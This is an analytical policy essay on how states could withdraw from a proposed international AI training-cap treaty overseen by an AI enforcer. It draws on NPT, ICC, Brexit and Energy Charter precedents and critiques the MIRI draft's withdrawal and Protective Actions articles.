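Lawyers can disagree about when, or whether, North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. If the 1993 suspension only paused the three-month notice period, North Korea left on 11 January 2003. If the suspension canceled the notice, the 2003 announcement started a new three-month period and North Korea left on 10 April. If that announcement was not a valid notice, North Korea never left. The parties have avoided choosing among these readings. At a treaty meeting in 2003, the chair kept North Korea's nameplate so that nobody had to rule on whether the country was still a party.

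An AI enforcer could not have left open whether North Korea was still a party. For the 89 days between the January and April dates, it would have had to treat the country's plutonium work either as a breach or as the activity of a state outside the treaty. Drafters can prevent this by providing that a state may cancel its notice but not pause it, and that any new notice starts a full new period. Otherwise a state could give notice once, pause on the last day, and stay one day from withdrawal for as long as it liked.

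### Where Iran's threats stand

According to Finke, no other state has used Article X, but Iran has come close enough to show what happens before a state gives notice. On 5 December 2026, when Iran was still a party, its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the country was not considering withdrawal but was debating whether to change its nuclear doctrine (ABC Color's *Araqchí afirma que "existe un debate" en Irán* (2026)).

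In September, Iranian lawmakers sent parliament's presiding board a bill to withdraw from the NPT, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). They had registered ten such proposals by the time UA.News published *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT*. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, called on the authorities to consider leaving the treaty (Press TV, *Iran’s Assembly of Experts*, 2026).

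Rezaei said in September that any decision would depend on Washington's behavior. This may explain why Iran has threatened to withdraw for so long without giving notice. While Iran remains a member, it can offer to stay in return for concessions. Giving notice would use up most of that leverage, and the United States and Israel might treat the notice as a reason to attack again.

If Iran did give notice, it would probably cite the bombing of its nuclear facilities as its grounds. Araghchi complained in Doha that membership "did not protect our programme". An attack on nuclear sites is clearly related to the subject of the NPT. But the IAEA's board had found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 and later reported it to the Security Council, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Article X doesn't require a state to be in compliance when it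 leaves, so Iran could be out in three months. If the Security Council had to approve the reasons, the United States could veto approval, and Russia or China could veto any resolution rejecting them.

Members of an AI agreement would have to tell the enforcer where their large data centers are, and a hostile government that obtained the list could use it to choose targets. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports that Iran has told the IAEA inspections can't resume until the American military threat ends. Drafters should expect members to make the same demand about monitored data centers. A ban on attacking those sites, with penalties for the attacker, would address the fear of attack better than an exit right for the victim.

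### How long treaties make states wait

The table gives the notice periods in some treaty texts and in the two AI proposals.

| Agreement | Notice | Reason required | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years | None | No exit before the end of 1936 |
| Ozone convention (1985) | 1 year | None | No notice in the first four years |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | 1 year | None | No notice in the first three years |
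| Nuclear ban treaty (2017) | 12 months | Extraordinary events | Wartime bar |
| Draft AI treaty, *Article XV* | 12 months | Extraordinary events | State must help certify that it can't build dangerous AI |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | 6 months | Extraordinary events | None |
| START (1991) | 6 months | Extraordinary events | None |
| Ottawa Convention (1997) | 6 months | Any, explained in full | Wartime bar |
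| Finke's AI proposal | 4 months | Extraordinary events | None |
| NPT (1968) | 3 months | Extraordinary events | None |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | 3 months | Extraordinary events | None |
| New START (2010) | 3 months | Extraordinary events | None |

Finke's appendix gives six months for the NPT, but Article X sets three.

His four months would be at the 28th percentile of notice periods in the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied. They found that notice is longer where cheating is tempting, which suggests a period above the middle of the range for a training cap. Cheating is also tempting under arms-control treaties, but most of those have short notice periods so that a state suddenly in danger can leave quickly.

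The text must also state when the notice period begins. Under the Ottawa Convention, it begins the day the depositary, the official who keeps the treaty's records, receives the notice. The NPT doesn't specify a starting day, and with some 190 parties to notify, the last could receive its copy weeks after the first.

### How much AI changes during a notice period

The NPT's drafters could assume that nuclear technology would change little in three months, but AI developers can't assume the same of AI. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of task that a system completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the number of hours a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024 and every 196 days since 2019. Two later estimates of the doubling time are close to four months, one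 in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026), which used a stricter 80% success rate, and one in *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026).

The table shows how many times longer the tasks would become during each notice period if these rates continued.

| Notice period | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 196 days |
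|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 4 months | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 6 months | 4.2 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 12 months | 17 | 8 | 3.6 |
| 2 years | about 290 | 64 | 13 |

These figures are rough. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks can't reliably measure anything above sixteen hours, a level the strongest models had already reached. Also, a task that takes a person eight times as long is not eight times as dangerous.

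The rates come from a period without a cap, so they describe a non-party with plenty of chips better than they describe the members. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. In the worst case, a leading member's AI would stop improving entirely while a non-party seven months behind continued at the old pace. The member would still be three months ahead after four months' notice, but five months behind after twelve. In practice, the member would keep improving its algorithms and data, and a non-party with fewer chips would move more slowly. Even so, a twelve-month notice period is longer than the assumed gap between the leading countries.

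### Calculating the length

Finke bases his four-month notice period on a scenario in which a non-party that was far behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit and starts building a data center for them. The fastest such build so far took about four months, so a member that gives notice when construction starts would be free to train by the time the non-party could. He assumes that members can't reliably predict or prevent the non-party's build-up and that construction won't get faster.

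His scenario also requires the member to notice the construction immediately and decide to leave the same day. Let *B* be the non-party's construction time and *D* the time a member takes to discover the project and decide. The longest notice period that still protects the member is

*N* ≤ *B* − *D*

If discovery takes a month and the decision two weeks, *D* is 1.5 months. The notice period can then be at most 2.5 months if the build takes four months, or 10.5 months if it takes twelve.

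The remaining members want the opposite. When a state gives notice, they need time *C* to agree on a response and time *P* to prepare data centers of their own, in case the departing state starts a large training run on its first free day. They are ready in time only if

*N* ≥ *C* + *P*

Suppose they need a month to agree. They then want at least five months' notice if preparation takes four months, and at least thirteen if it takes twelve. When members and non-parties build at the same speed, *P* equals *B*, and the two demands are always *C* + *D* apart, which is 2.5 months here. An AI enforcer that watched for construction in non-party states could shorten discovery time, but governments would still need time to decide.

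Both demands can be met if the members prepare faster than an outsider can build. This is plausible, because a training cap would still let members run large data centers for existing models. If they could convert those data centers to training in two weeks, a notice period of 1.5 to 2.5 months would suit everyone. An agreement that required members to dismantle their large clusters would lose this advantage. *Article XV* accepts that loss to allow a year for removing the departing state's chips.

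Drafters could also set two notice periods. A state would wait about two months if the members confirmed that a non-party was building a data center above the limit, and twelve months if it relied on its own judgment of extraordinary events. The enforcer could help with the first test, since satellite images and power use are better evidence of construction than of a threat to a state's supreme interests. But the shorter period would invite abuse, because a member could secretly send chips to a friendly non-party and then cite that country's data center as its reason to leave. Drafters could deny the shorter period to any state that had supplied the non-party, but the other members would have to prove the supply within weeks.

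### Who may speak for a state

Article 67 of the Vienna Convention requires a state to withdraw through a written instrument sent to the other parties. If the head of state, head of government or foreign minister has not signed it, the others may ask for proof that the sender has authority to act.

Iran's case shows why an enforcer would need such a rule. On 21 November Abolfazl Zohrevand, a member of parliament's national security committee, said that Iran had already "fallen out of the NPT" and needed no further announcement (TASS's *Iran actually no longer NPT member after strikes on its nuclear facilities*). Two days later the foreign ministry's spokesman said that Iran was still a party and that no decision to leave had reached the ministry (TASS's *Iran has yet to communicate its decision regarding NPT membership to MFA*). Zohrevand's remark has no effect under Article 67, but an enforcer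 that relied on news reports could have treated it as a withdrawal and released Iran.

An enforcer should not infer a withdrawal from a state's conduct. The IAEA's head said in November that Iran had given the agency no information about its declared nuclear material since June 2025, yet Iran still calls itself a party. If a state stops answering an AI enforcer, the enforcer should treat this as a possible breach, because otherwise a state could skip the notice period by going silent.

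It is harder to know whether an official had authority under domestic law. The chair of the same Iranian committee said parliament would pass a withdrawal law once the state had made the decision, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Iran ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*. The foreign ministry's spokesman had said in June that the government would have to carry out such a law if parliament passed it. These accounts don't make clear who decides first. Iran's supreme leader also outranks its president, so even "head of state" is ambiguous there.

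In October 2016 South Africa's government gave notice that it was leaving the International Criminal Court (ICC). A court there ruled in February 2017 that the government should have asked parliament first, and the government canceled the notice in March. The ICC's founding treaty requires a year's notice. If it had required only three months, as the NPT does, South Africa would have left before the court ruled.

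An AI enforcer would be a poor judge of whether a withdrawal is valid under each party's constitution. When it joins, each party could instead name the offices whose signatures count on a withdrawal notice, and update the list in peacetime. The notice period would leave time for domestic courts to object.

### Coups and forged notices

A list of offices that can give notice doesn't help when two people claim the same office. In January 2024 the military governments of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, which had all taken power in coups, announced that they were leaving the West African bloc ECOWAS immediately. ECOWAS held them to the year's notice its treaty requires but accepted that the juntas could speak for their countries, and the exits took effect in January 2025. After Myanmar's 2021 coup, the UN General Assembly put off deciding who represented the country, and the overthrown government's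 ambassador kept the seat.

Drafters could provide that a withdrawal notice from a government that took power by force has no effect until a majority of the other parties recognize that government. But those parties would have an interest in refusing, since recognition would let the state leave. A better rule might be to accept the notice and apply the longest notice period in the agreement. If the old government returned within that time, it could cancel the notice. The coup's leaders could still withdraw lawfully, which matters if they would otherwise attack the AI enforcer.

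Forgery is a risk because a withdrawal notice would have immediate consequences. If the enforcer stopped issuing chip permits to states that left, a rival could forge a notice to shut down another country's data centers. A faction inside a government, or an AI company that wanted to escape the cap, might forge one to free its own country. A recorded speech by the president would be weak proof now that AI can imitate voices and faces.

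Each party could register cryptographic keys with the depositary and require, say, three of five senior officials to sign a notice, so that one stolen key would not be enough to forge it. Confirmation in person by an ambassador would catch most remaining forgeries, and the notice period could still run from the day the signed notice arrived.

Requiring signing keys can also prevent a legitimate government from withdrawing. If the officials who held the keys died in an attack or fled abroad after losing an election, the new government could not sign its own withdrawal, and officials who had fled perhaps still could. The agreement therefore needs a slower paper route, in which the depositary confirms the government's identity by ordinary diplomatic means. Under either route, the enforcer should act on the depositary's certificate and should not receive notices directly, because it has a stake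 in who remains a member.

### Taking notice back

Under Article 68 of the Vienna Convention, a state may revoke its notice at any time before it takes effect. The leading case is *Wightman*, which the European Union's Court of Justice decided in December 2018. Britain had given notice in March 2017 that it would leave the EU, and a group of politicians asked whether it could revoke that notice without the other members' permission.

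The EU's Council and Commission argued that revocation should need the unanimous consent of the other governments. Otherwise, they warned, a state could revoke its notice shortly before the two-year deadline and give a new one, restarting the negotiating period whenever talks went badly. The court disagreed, reasoning that a state has a sovereign right to leave and that letting others refuse a revocation could force it out against its will. But the revocation had to be in writing, "unequivocal and unconditional", and had to follow a democratic process under the state's own constitution. North Korea's 1993 suspension of its withdrawal would have failed that test because it was to last only as long as North Korea considered necessary.

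The Council's worry is more serious in an AI agreement. Each notice would push the other members to prepare for the withdrawal, and some would convert data centers or give notice themselves. A state could revoke its notice on the last day, after its rivals had spent months preparing, and give notice again the next year. It could also use repeated notices to learn how quickly its rivals respond.

Requiring the other members' consent to revoke a withdrawal notice would discourage states from giving notice as a bluff, but it would also let a hostile government keep out a state that wanted to return to the limits. Members of a training cap should usually want that state back. A milder rule would let any state revoke freely but double its notice period if it gave notice again within five years. This would discourage bluffing and still let states return, though a state that had bluffed once would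 have to wait longer to withdraw in a real emergency.

The withdrawal deadline has to be exact. The UK left the EU at 11 p.m. London time on 31 January 2020 because the deadline was midnight in Brussels. If an AI enforcer changes a state's status at a set second, the agreement needs to specify the time zone and provide a depositary who can accept a revocation in the middle of the night.

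## Deciding what a departing state returns and still owes

When a state's notice period runs out, it may still hold chips that it could buy only as a member, a copy of a model that the members built together, and years of inspection reports about its rivals. If drafters ignore this, a state can join, collect what it wants and leave. Treaties have dealt with the problem by holding former members liable for breaches they committed before leaving, keeping some duties in force after exit, and letting suppliers reclaim what they supplied.

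Unless the treaty or its parties set different terms, Article 70 of the Vienna Convention applies. Once a withdrawal takes effect, the state no longer has to perform the treaty, but it keeps the rights and debts the treaty has already created through its operation. A former member of an AI agreement would therefore still own the chips it had paid for and owe any unpaid dues, but inspectors would lose their right to see the chips.

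### Liability for earlier breaches

In Resolution 1887, the UN Security Council (2009) affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations of the NPT that it committed before withdrawing. The White House described the resolution's provisions as a way to deter withdrawal. The Council set no deadline for claims, but it named no court to hear them and specified no penalty.

Judges at the International Criminal Court (ICC) have ruled on a state that left while under scrutiny. In February 2018 the ICC's prosecutor opened a preliminary examination of killings in the Philippines' war on drugs. The Philippines gave notice of withdrawal a month later and ceased to be a member on 17 March 2019. The prosecutor did not ask to open a full investigation until 2021. In March 2025, under a government that had fallen out with former president Rodrigo Duterte, Philippine police arrested him and sent him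 to The Hague.

Article 127(2) of the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, preserves any matter that was "already under consideration" when a withdrawal takes effect. Duterte's lawyers argued that a preliminary examination came too early to count, and that the Philippines had to be a member when the judges authorized the investigation. The Appeals Chamber rejected both arguments by a majority on 22 April 2026. Ochoa's *A Not So Clean Break* (2026) explains that the judges separated the existence of jurisdiction, which lasts as long as membership, from its exercise, which Article 127(2) can permit after withdrawal. They thought letting a government escape by withdrawing once it learned of an examination would defeat the treaty's purpose. Judge Gocha Lordkipanidze dissented, arguing that a situation comes under consideration only when the court formally authorizes an investigation (Sinaking,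 *ICC rejects Duterte’s plea, affirms jurisdiction over drug war case*, 2026). ABC News reported on 30 November that Duterte's trial was due to open that day (*Ex-Philippine President Duterte's trial opens at International Criminal Court*, 2026).

The majority also set a limit, reasoning that a right to withdraw would mean little if the court could begin exercising its jurisdiction at any time afterward. It seems to follow that the court cannot pursue crimes nobody had started to examine by the exit date.

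That limit would cause trouble in an AI agreement, where a secret training run might be discovered only when a former member released a surprisingly strong model. An AI enforcer could also easily open a file on every data center in every member state each morning. If each file counted as a matter under consideration, no state could leave without a case pending against it. Drafters could require a panel of officials to approve any examination that continues after a state leaves, and allow new claims for perhaps three years after the exit. The depositary would need to seal the enforcer's records on the exit date and give the departing state a copy, so that neither side could alter them unnoticed.

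Liability also depends on someone being able to collect. Burundi left the ICC in 2017 but still had to cooperate with an investigation, because the judges had authorized the investigation before the exit took effect. Ochoa notes that murders, torture and disappearances have continued there with almost no one punished. The United States left the World Health Organization with about $260 million unpaid, although Congress had promised in 1948 that the country would pay its dues for the current year before leaving. A deposit that members pay on joining would cover debts of that size, but it would hardly cover the value of a successful breakout.

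### Duties that outlast membership

The best-known survival clause is in the Energy Charter Treaty, signed in 1994, which lets foreign energy investors take governments to arbitration. Agence Europe's *EESC calls for legal mechanisms to be explored* notes that the clause protects existing investments for 20 years after a withdrawal takes effect. Italy left at the start of 2016. In 2017 a British oil company, Rockhopper, brought a claim over an offshore field that Italy had blocked. Italy objected that the treaty did not cover claims by investors from other EU countries, which then included Britain. The tribunal rejected the objection, heard the case even though Italy had already left, and in 2022 awarded Rockhopper about €190 million. A committee annulled the award in 2025 because of a problem with one of the arbitrators.

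The European Union decided to leave the Energy Charter Treaty in May 2024. Investors had been claiming damages over projects that governments blocked for conflicting with climate goals, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *EU officially withdraws from Energy Charter Treaty* (2024). The exit took effect in June 2025, so the treaty's 20-year survival clause runs until 2045.

The Belgian Foreign Ministry's *Energy Charter Treaty* reports that on 26 June 2024 the EU and 26 of its member states signed a declaration meant to stop the treaty's survival clause from applying among themselves. They rely on a 2021 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that the treaty's arbitration clause does not cover disputes between an investor from one member state and the government of another. If investors never had a right to arbitration in such disputes, the survival clause had nothing to prolong. The EU approved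 a binding agreement to the same effect in *Decision (EU) 2025/1904* (2025). In the agreement's preamble, the parties regret that tribunals keep accepting such cases anyway.

The agreement doesn't bind Hungary, which made its own declaration, and it expressly leaves non-EU investors' rights unchanged. Schaugg and Nikièma (2024), in *Model Inter Se Agreement to Neutralize the Survival Clause*, drafted a text that would let the EU and willing non-EU members neutralize the clause among themselves. The law firm Gherson's *Declaration of EU member states on non-applicability of ECT arbitration provisions intra-EU* gives the argument against all such efforts, that survival clauses exist to protect people who invested in reliance on them.

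Governments that wrote a survival clause found it hard to cancel even when nearly all of them wanted to, because private companies kept bringing claims under it and tribunals kept hearing them. In an AI agreement, the beneficiaries would mainly be the remaining members, who could waive a surviving duty if the agreement included a voting rule for doing so. Drafters should be wary of giving chip makers or cloud companies enforceable rights, since those companies might later block a waiver that every government favored.

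Twenty years is also far too long for most AI assets. If algorithms keep improving at the rate cited in the MIRI draft, after three years a state could match a shared model with about 1/27 of the original computation, so a ban on using its copy of the model would protect little by then. But a departing state should keep the location of another member's data center secret for as long as the data center exists, so no single survival period would suit every duty.

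### Inspections tied to membership or to the item

Most NPT members without nuclear weapons have an inspection agreement based on a 1972 IAEA model called INFCIRC/153. The agreement covers all the nuclear material in the country, but it lasts only while the state belongs to the NPT. If Iran left, its agreement would end on the day its withdrawal took effect.

An older type of safeguards agreement, based on INFCIRC/66, covers particular reactors, equipment or fuel. Under these agreements, inspectors visit some facilities in India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the NPT. The duty attaches to the item, so it continues even if a state leaves the NPT. But inspectors see only the listed items, and a state can run a weapons program in the next building.

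Pierre Goldschmidt, who headed the IAEA's safeguards department until 2005, proposed that the Security Council adopt a binding resolution in advance, covering any state that left the NPT after the IAEA had found it in non-compliance. Inspectors would seal and then remove whatever the state had obtained or built with foreign help under its inspection agreement. He also wanted states with especially sensitive plants to accept item-based inspections as a backup. George Bunn and Roland Timerbaev, who had negotiated the NPT for the United States and the Soviet Union, put more weight on the Council's judgment in each case. They argued that the treaty requires notice to the Council so that it can decide whether a withdrawal threatens peace. If it found a threat, the Council could order inspections to continue, unless a permanent member vetoed the order. Goldschmidt's proposal avoids a veto during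 a crisis, but the permanent members would have to give up that veto beforehand.

The Council has adopted neither idea. In Resolution 1887 it only urged exporters to require in their supply contracts that inspections of supplied items continue even if the buyer ends its agreement with the IAEA. This is less than Goldschmidt wanted, but a supply contract doesn't end when the buyer or seller leaves a treaty.

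The same clause would suit AI chips. Every buyer under the agreement could be required to accept inspections for the chips' working life, whether or not it remained a member. The clause would be stricter than it looks, because even a small error in counting the chips would matter. If a former member had bought 100,000 H100 chips and inspectors lost track of 2% of them, the 2,000 missing chips could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations, the cap in the MIRI draft, in about two weeks. This estimate assumes that an H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second and that the run achieves 40% of that, as large training runs might.

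### Taking back what members supplied

The Security Council also encouraged exporters to reserve a right of return. If a buyer ended its inspection agreement or the IAEA found it in breach, the exporter could demand back the nuclear material and equipment it had supplied, along with any plutonium or enriched uranium made with them. American law has required a similar right in nuclear cooperation agreements since 1978.

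A right to take back supplied equipment can be hard to use. A reactor that has operated for years, for example, is too radioactive to ship home. Canada gave India a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States supplied heavy water for it, after India promised to use both peacefully. India used the reactor to make the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear explosion, which it called peaceful. Canada cut off nuclear cooperation but never got the reactor back, and India ran it until 2010.

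Britain's departure from Euratom, the European nuclear community, was friendlier. Euratom formally owned the enriched uranium and plutonium in its members' civil programs, and its inspectors checked them. Britain held about 140 tonnes of civil plutonium, which nobody proposed to move. Under the withdrawal agreement, Euratom's ownership of material in Britain ended with the transition period on 31 December 2020. Britain took over the inspection equipment and reimbursed Euratom for its value. It also had to run its own inspection system, as effective as Euratom's, and it signed a new agreement with the IAEA to replace the one it had shared with Euratom. The two sides had almost four years to arrange this, and nobody feared what Britain would do with the material because it already had nuclear weapons.

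Chips are easier to return than reactors, since a state can load them onto aircraft. *Article XV* would have a departing state hand over or disable its large clusters, whoever had paid for them. A milder rule would cover only chips the state got through the agreement, and would require a refund of their remaining value. If they cost $10 billion and had served two years of a five-year life, the refund would be $6 billion. The state should return the chips during the notice period, while others can still enforce its duties, and the depositary could release the money as each shipment arrived.

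A state planning a breakout would rather keep the chips than take the refund. If the chips needed regular permits to train models, the enforcer could stop issuing them to a state that refused the refund, while still letting its chips run existing models.

Drafters would also have to decide whether a departing state must surrender the models it trained on these chips, which are the counterpart of plutonium produced in a supplied reactor. Members would gain little by demanding them, because the state could hand over a model's weights and keep a copy, and companies may have already sold the models to millions of customers. It makes more sense to limit the rule to hardware.

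Recall rights also favor countries that make their own chips, because those countries could keep their chips when they withdraw, while importers would have to return theirs. Drafters could balance this by requiring a departing supplier not to disable chips it had already sold, and to provide software updates and spare parts for a few years.

### Shared models, inspection data and knowledge

No one can prove that a state has deleted its last copy of a shared model. Members could avoid the problem by never handing out the weights. They would run the model on computers in several countries and let each member use it remotely, so a state that left would lose access.

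When Britain left the EU, it lost access to the encrypted signal that Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, provides for governments and their armed forces. It did not recover the roughly £1.2 billion it had put into the system. Cutting off Britain's access protected the signal well, but a cautious government would fear similar treatment if it joined an AI-enforced agreement. If its hospitals or its army came to depend on the shared model, losing access could hurt more than any penalty. The government would want access to continue for a few months after its exit while it found a replacement.

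If members received the weights, drafters could bar a former member from using them for a set period. Engineers can sometimes recognize a copied model from the pattern of its answers, which might catch a state that offered the model to the public but would not catch one that ran it inside a military network.

Inspection data is similar, because a state can't return what its analysts have read. The Brexit agreement kept Britain bound to protect classified information it had received from the EU, and an AI agreement could copy that rule. Members could also share less data in the first place. The IAEA keeps most of its inspection data confidential and reports conclusions to its members. An AI enforcer could likewise tell each government whether its rivals were within the limits, without revealing where their data centers were. Governments would then have to trust the enforcer's conclusions,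 which is uncomfortable if they suspect a malfunction, so a panel of inspectors from several countries could check samples of the raw data. The remaining members should also be bound to secrecy, since they would know the departing state's sites.

Knowledge is the hardest asset to control. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch company that helped develop uranium centrifuges. He took the designs home, and Pakistan built its enrichment program on them. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, and an appeal court overturned the conviction on procedural grounds, but by then the outcome made no practical difference.

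Nuclear exporters found a partial answer. Under their 1978 guidelines on transfers of enrichment and reprocessing technology, if the buyer built another plant of the same type within an agreed period, often twenty years, it was presumed to have used the imported knowledge, and inspectors could visit the new plant too. The exporter therefore didn't have to prove that the buyer had used that knowledge. This presumption would work badly for AI. Inspectors can see what type a centrifuge plant is, but a training method may be a few hundred lines of code, and rivals often discover or publish the same method within months, so almost any new model would trigger the presumption.

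The remaining option is to control what members share with a state before it leaves. Members could delay the release of methods that make models more capable until they expected outsiders to have them anyway. Safety research is better shared early, because the other members benefit if a state that has left can still detect a dangerous model. Some research improves both capability and safety, and governments would argue about whether to delay it.

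### What heavy duties cost

Each of these rules makes it safer to let a state leave, but together they can make leaving pointless. A state that had lost its chips and AI services, and still had inspectors in its remaining data centers, would be outside the agreement mainly in name. This matters most when a non-party is about to overtake the members, which is when Finke thinks a withdrawal right is needed. A member that had to give up its chips before it could respond would have no use for the right. Drafters could let such a state keep its chips if the other members confirmed the threat, and apply the return rule to states that left for other reasons.

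The invented example from the discussion of permanence suggests how heavy duties that survive withdrawal could discourage states from joining. In that example, an agreement with an exit right gave a state a gain of 6 if it went well and a loss of 10 if it went badly. Suppose that these duties raise the gain to 7, because partners share more freely, but raise the loss to 25. For a government that puts the chance of failure at 5%, the agreement's expected value rises slightly, from 5.2 to 5.4. For one that puts it at 20%, the value falls from 2.8 to 0.6. States would join only if they put the chance of failure below about 22%, down from 37.5%.

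There is little direct evidence on whether duties that continue after withdrawal deter states from joining an agreement. Wu finds that long survival periods can suit a host country, but this doesn't settle the question because the treaties involved protect investors and don't restrict anything like AI training.

The most defensible principle is probably the one behind INFCIRC/66, that a state's duties depend on what it received. A former member would still have to allow inspections of the chips it was supplied and keep its partners' secrets, but the training cap would no longer apply to it. A state with enough chips of its own could therefore start a dangerous training run the day it left. Preventing this would mean keeping every member under the cap indefinitely, and drafters who want that should explicitly ban withdrawal.

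The table applies that principle to each asset.

| What the state has | Rule after notice of withdrawal | Closest precedent | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips supplied under the agreement | Return for a refund before exit, or accept inspection until they wear out | Suppliers' recall rights; INFCIRC/66 | Inspectors, by serial number; the enforcer, through permits |
| Remote use of a shared model | Access ends after a few months | Britain and Galileo | The members that host the model |
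| Copies of a shared model | Delete them, with a ban on use for about three years | None close | Nobody reliably; engineers might recognize public use |
| Inspection data about others | Secrecy while the sites operate | Britain and EU classified information | Intelligence services, after a leak |
| Methods that make AI more capable | No duty after exit; members delay sharing beforehand | The 1978 presumption on nuclear technology | Nobody |
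| Safety research | Keep and use freely | None needed | No check needed |
| Responsibility for past breaches | Claims for about three years | The Philippines and the ICC | A panel of officials, from sealed records |

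## Instructing the enforcer how to treat a departing state

Rules about chips and secrets cover what a departing state holds, but the enforcer also needs instructions on how to treat the state itself. On the day a withdrawal takes effect, the enforcer must either stop acting against that state or have a reason to continue.

Drafters can choose among three approaches to a departing state. Under release, the state becomes an ordinary non-party on its exit date, and the enforcer leaves it alone. Under conditional release, the state can leave only after someone certifies that it cannot build what the agreement forbids. Under continuing reach, the state leaves on its exit date, but the members may still act against it if it starts building what the agreement forbids.

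### The case for and against each posture

Release is the easiest posture to program, and it puts a former member in the same position as a country that never joined. Finke recommends allowing withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances, which amounts to release if drafters attach no further conditions. The best argument for release is that a government that can really leave has less reason to refuse to join or to sabotage the enforcer after joining. The main problem is how quickly a released state could act. A state with 100,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations, the cap in the MIRI draft, in about seven hours. The other members know this when they receive the withdrawal notice, so they may start preparing to race before the departing state has done anything.

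Conditional release addresses that fear. A government that is leaving because the dues are too high or the inspectors too intrusive loses little by proving that it can't build superintelligence, and its neighbors then have no reason to race. But someone has to certify the proof, and the remaining members may prefer to withhold certification. A state that wants to leave because an outsider is about to overtake everyone could never qualify, since it is leaving to train advanced AI.

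The argument for continuing reach is that a dangerous training run is equally dangerous whoever carries it out. If members may act against countries that never joined, exempting former members would let states gain immunity by withdrawing. The main problem with continuing reach is that it requires judgments about a country that inspectors can no longer visit. If 5% of former members started a secret project, and satellites and power records revealed 80% of such projects but also raised a false alarm about 5% of innocent states, only about 46% of alarms would be true. If inspections cut the false alarm rate to 0.5%, about 89% would be. These numbers are invented, but in general the evidence gets worse just as acting on it becomes more dangerous.

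### What the MIRI draft would do

The MIRI draft combines the last two postures. Under *Article XV*, a withdrawing state must give twelve months' notice and spend the year helping others certify that it will be unable to "develop, train, post-train, or deploy" dangerous AI. It must move every chip cluster larger than sixteen H100s and its advanced chipmaking equipment into approved custody, or permanently disable them. Under the article's last paragraph, a former member can still face what the draft calls Protective Actions.

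Article XII of *If Anyone Builds It* lets a member act against any state, party or not, given credible evidence that the state is trying to build superintelligence or is about to. Permitted actions include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware, and they must be necessary and proportionate. Outside emergencies, members should first try sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. The acting member must publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and the Executive Council reviews the action afterward.

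The draft gives all these jobs to people and governments. An AI enforcer could take over the monitoring and some of the certification, but it would need more precise instructions than the draft provides.

The two published versions of the withdrawal article agree on the length of notice, the duty to disarm and the exposure afterward, but differ on who certifies the disarmament. In the version on the book's website, an international agency does. In the paper by Scher and colleagues, a technical body and members of the Executive Council do, and the Council approves where the chips go. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the Council acts by consensus, so if either founding member, the United States or China, were leaving, it could block any plan for its own chips. An agency would avoid that deadlock only if neither country controlled it.

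The website's Article XII also has a small mistake in one sentence, where an action ends once "AIAI" verifies that the threat is gone. The rest of the article assigns that role to an agency with a different acronym, and the paper's version has "the coalition" in place of "AIAI". A lawyer would overlook the mistake, but software told to wait for verification from AIAI might never end the action.

A larger gap is that neither version says that the exit is postponed if certification is still incomplete after twelve months. Read literally, the state leaves on time, and the only pressure on it to finish certification is the threat of Protective Actions. MIRI describes certification as steps that the Council and technical body "may" take, which fits that reading. An enforcer needs the drafters to settle this, because the next day it must treat the state as either a party that has failed to disarm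 or a non-party with a data center.

The certificate's wording is also too broad. It covers the ability to deploy any system above the agreement's thresholds, including some that already exist. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B took about four and five times as much computation to train, respectively, as the cap allows. Both are free to download, and gpt-oss-120B runs on a single H100, so nobody could certify that a country is unable to run it. The drafters presumably meant new models, since members may go on using existing ones, but an enforcer that took the wording literally could refuse every certificate.

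A state could also still reach the cap after its covered clusters are removed. A cluster of sixteen H100s would need about five years to do so, but a state could keep a hundred such clusters without any counting as covered. If it could link them efficiently, which is difficult over slow connections, they would need about eighteen days. The draft's particular withdrawal terms were proposed with little confidence and with the expectation that governments would negotiate them heavily.

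### Whether a right to leave disarmed is a right

*Article XV* lets each state judge its own reasons for leaving, but it requires more of a state that leaves than of one that stays. Members keep their large clusters in monitored facilities and use them to run existing models, while a departing state must give its clusters up. In exchange, it is no longer subject to inspections, dues or future rule changes, but it can still face a military strike for research that the agreement restricts.

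This gives a determined government a reason to cheat instead of leaving. A state that breaks the agreement keeps its chips and risks Protective Actions. A state that leaves lawfully loses its chips and still carries some of that risk. Let *V* be the value of the chips, *L* the damage from an attack, and *q* the chance of being attacked after breaking the agreement or after leaving lawfully. The lawful route is better only if

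*q*(break) − *q*(leave) > *V* / *L*

If a state values the chips at 10 and the harm from an attack at 40, cooperating is worthwhile only if cheating would raise the chance of attack by at least 25 percentage points. The draft relies on that difference, since it presents cooperation during the notice year as a way to avoid Protective Actions. A state with no large clusters gives an attacker little to aim at. But if other members would probably hesitate to bomb a nuclear-armed cheat, the difference could be close to zero for the countries that matter most.

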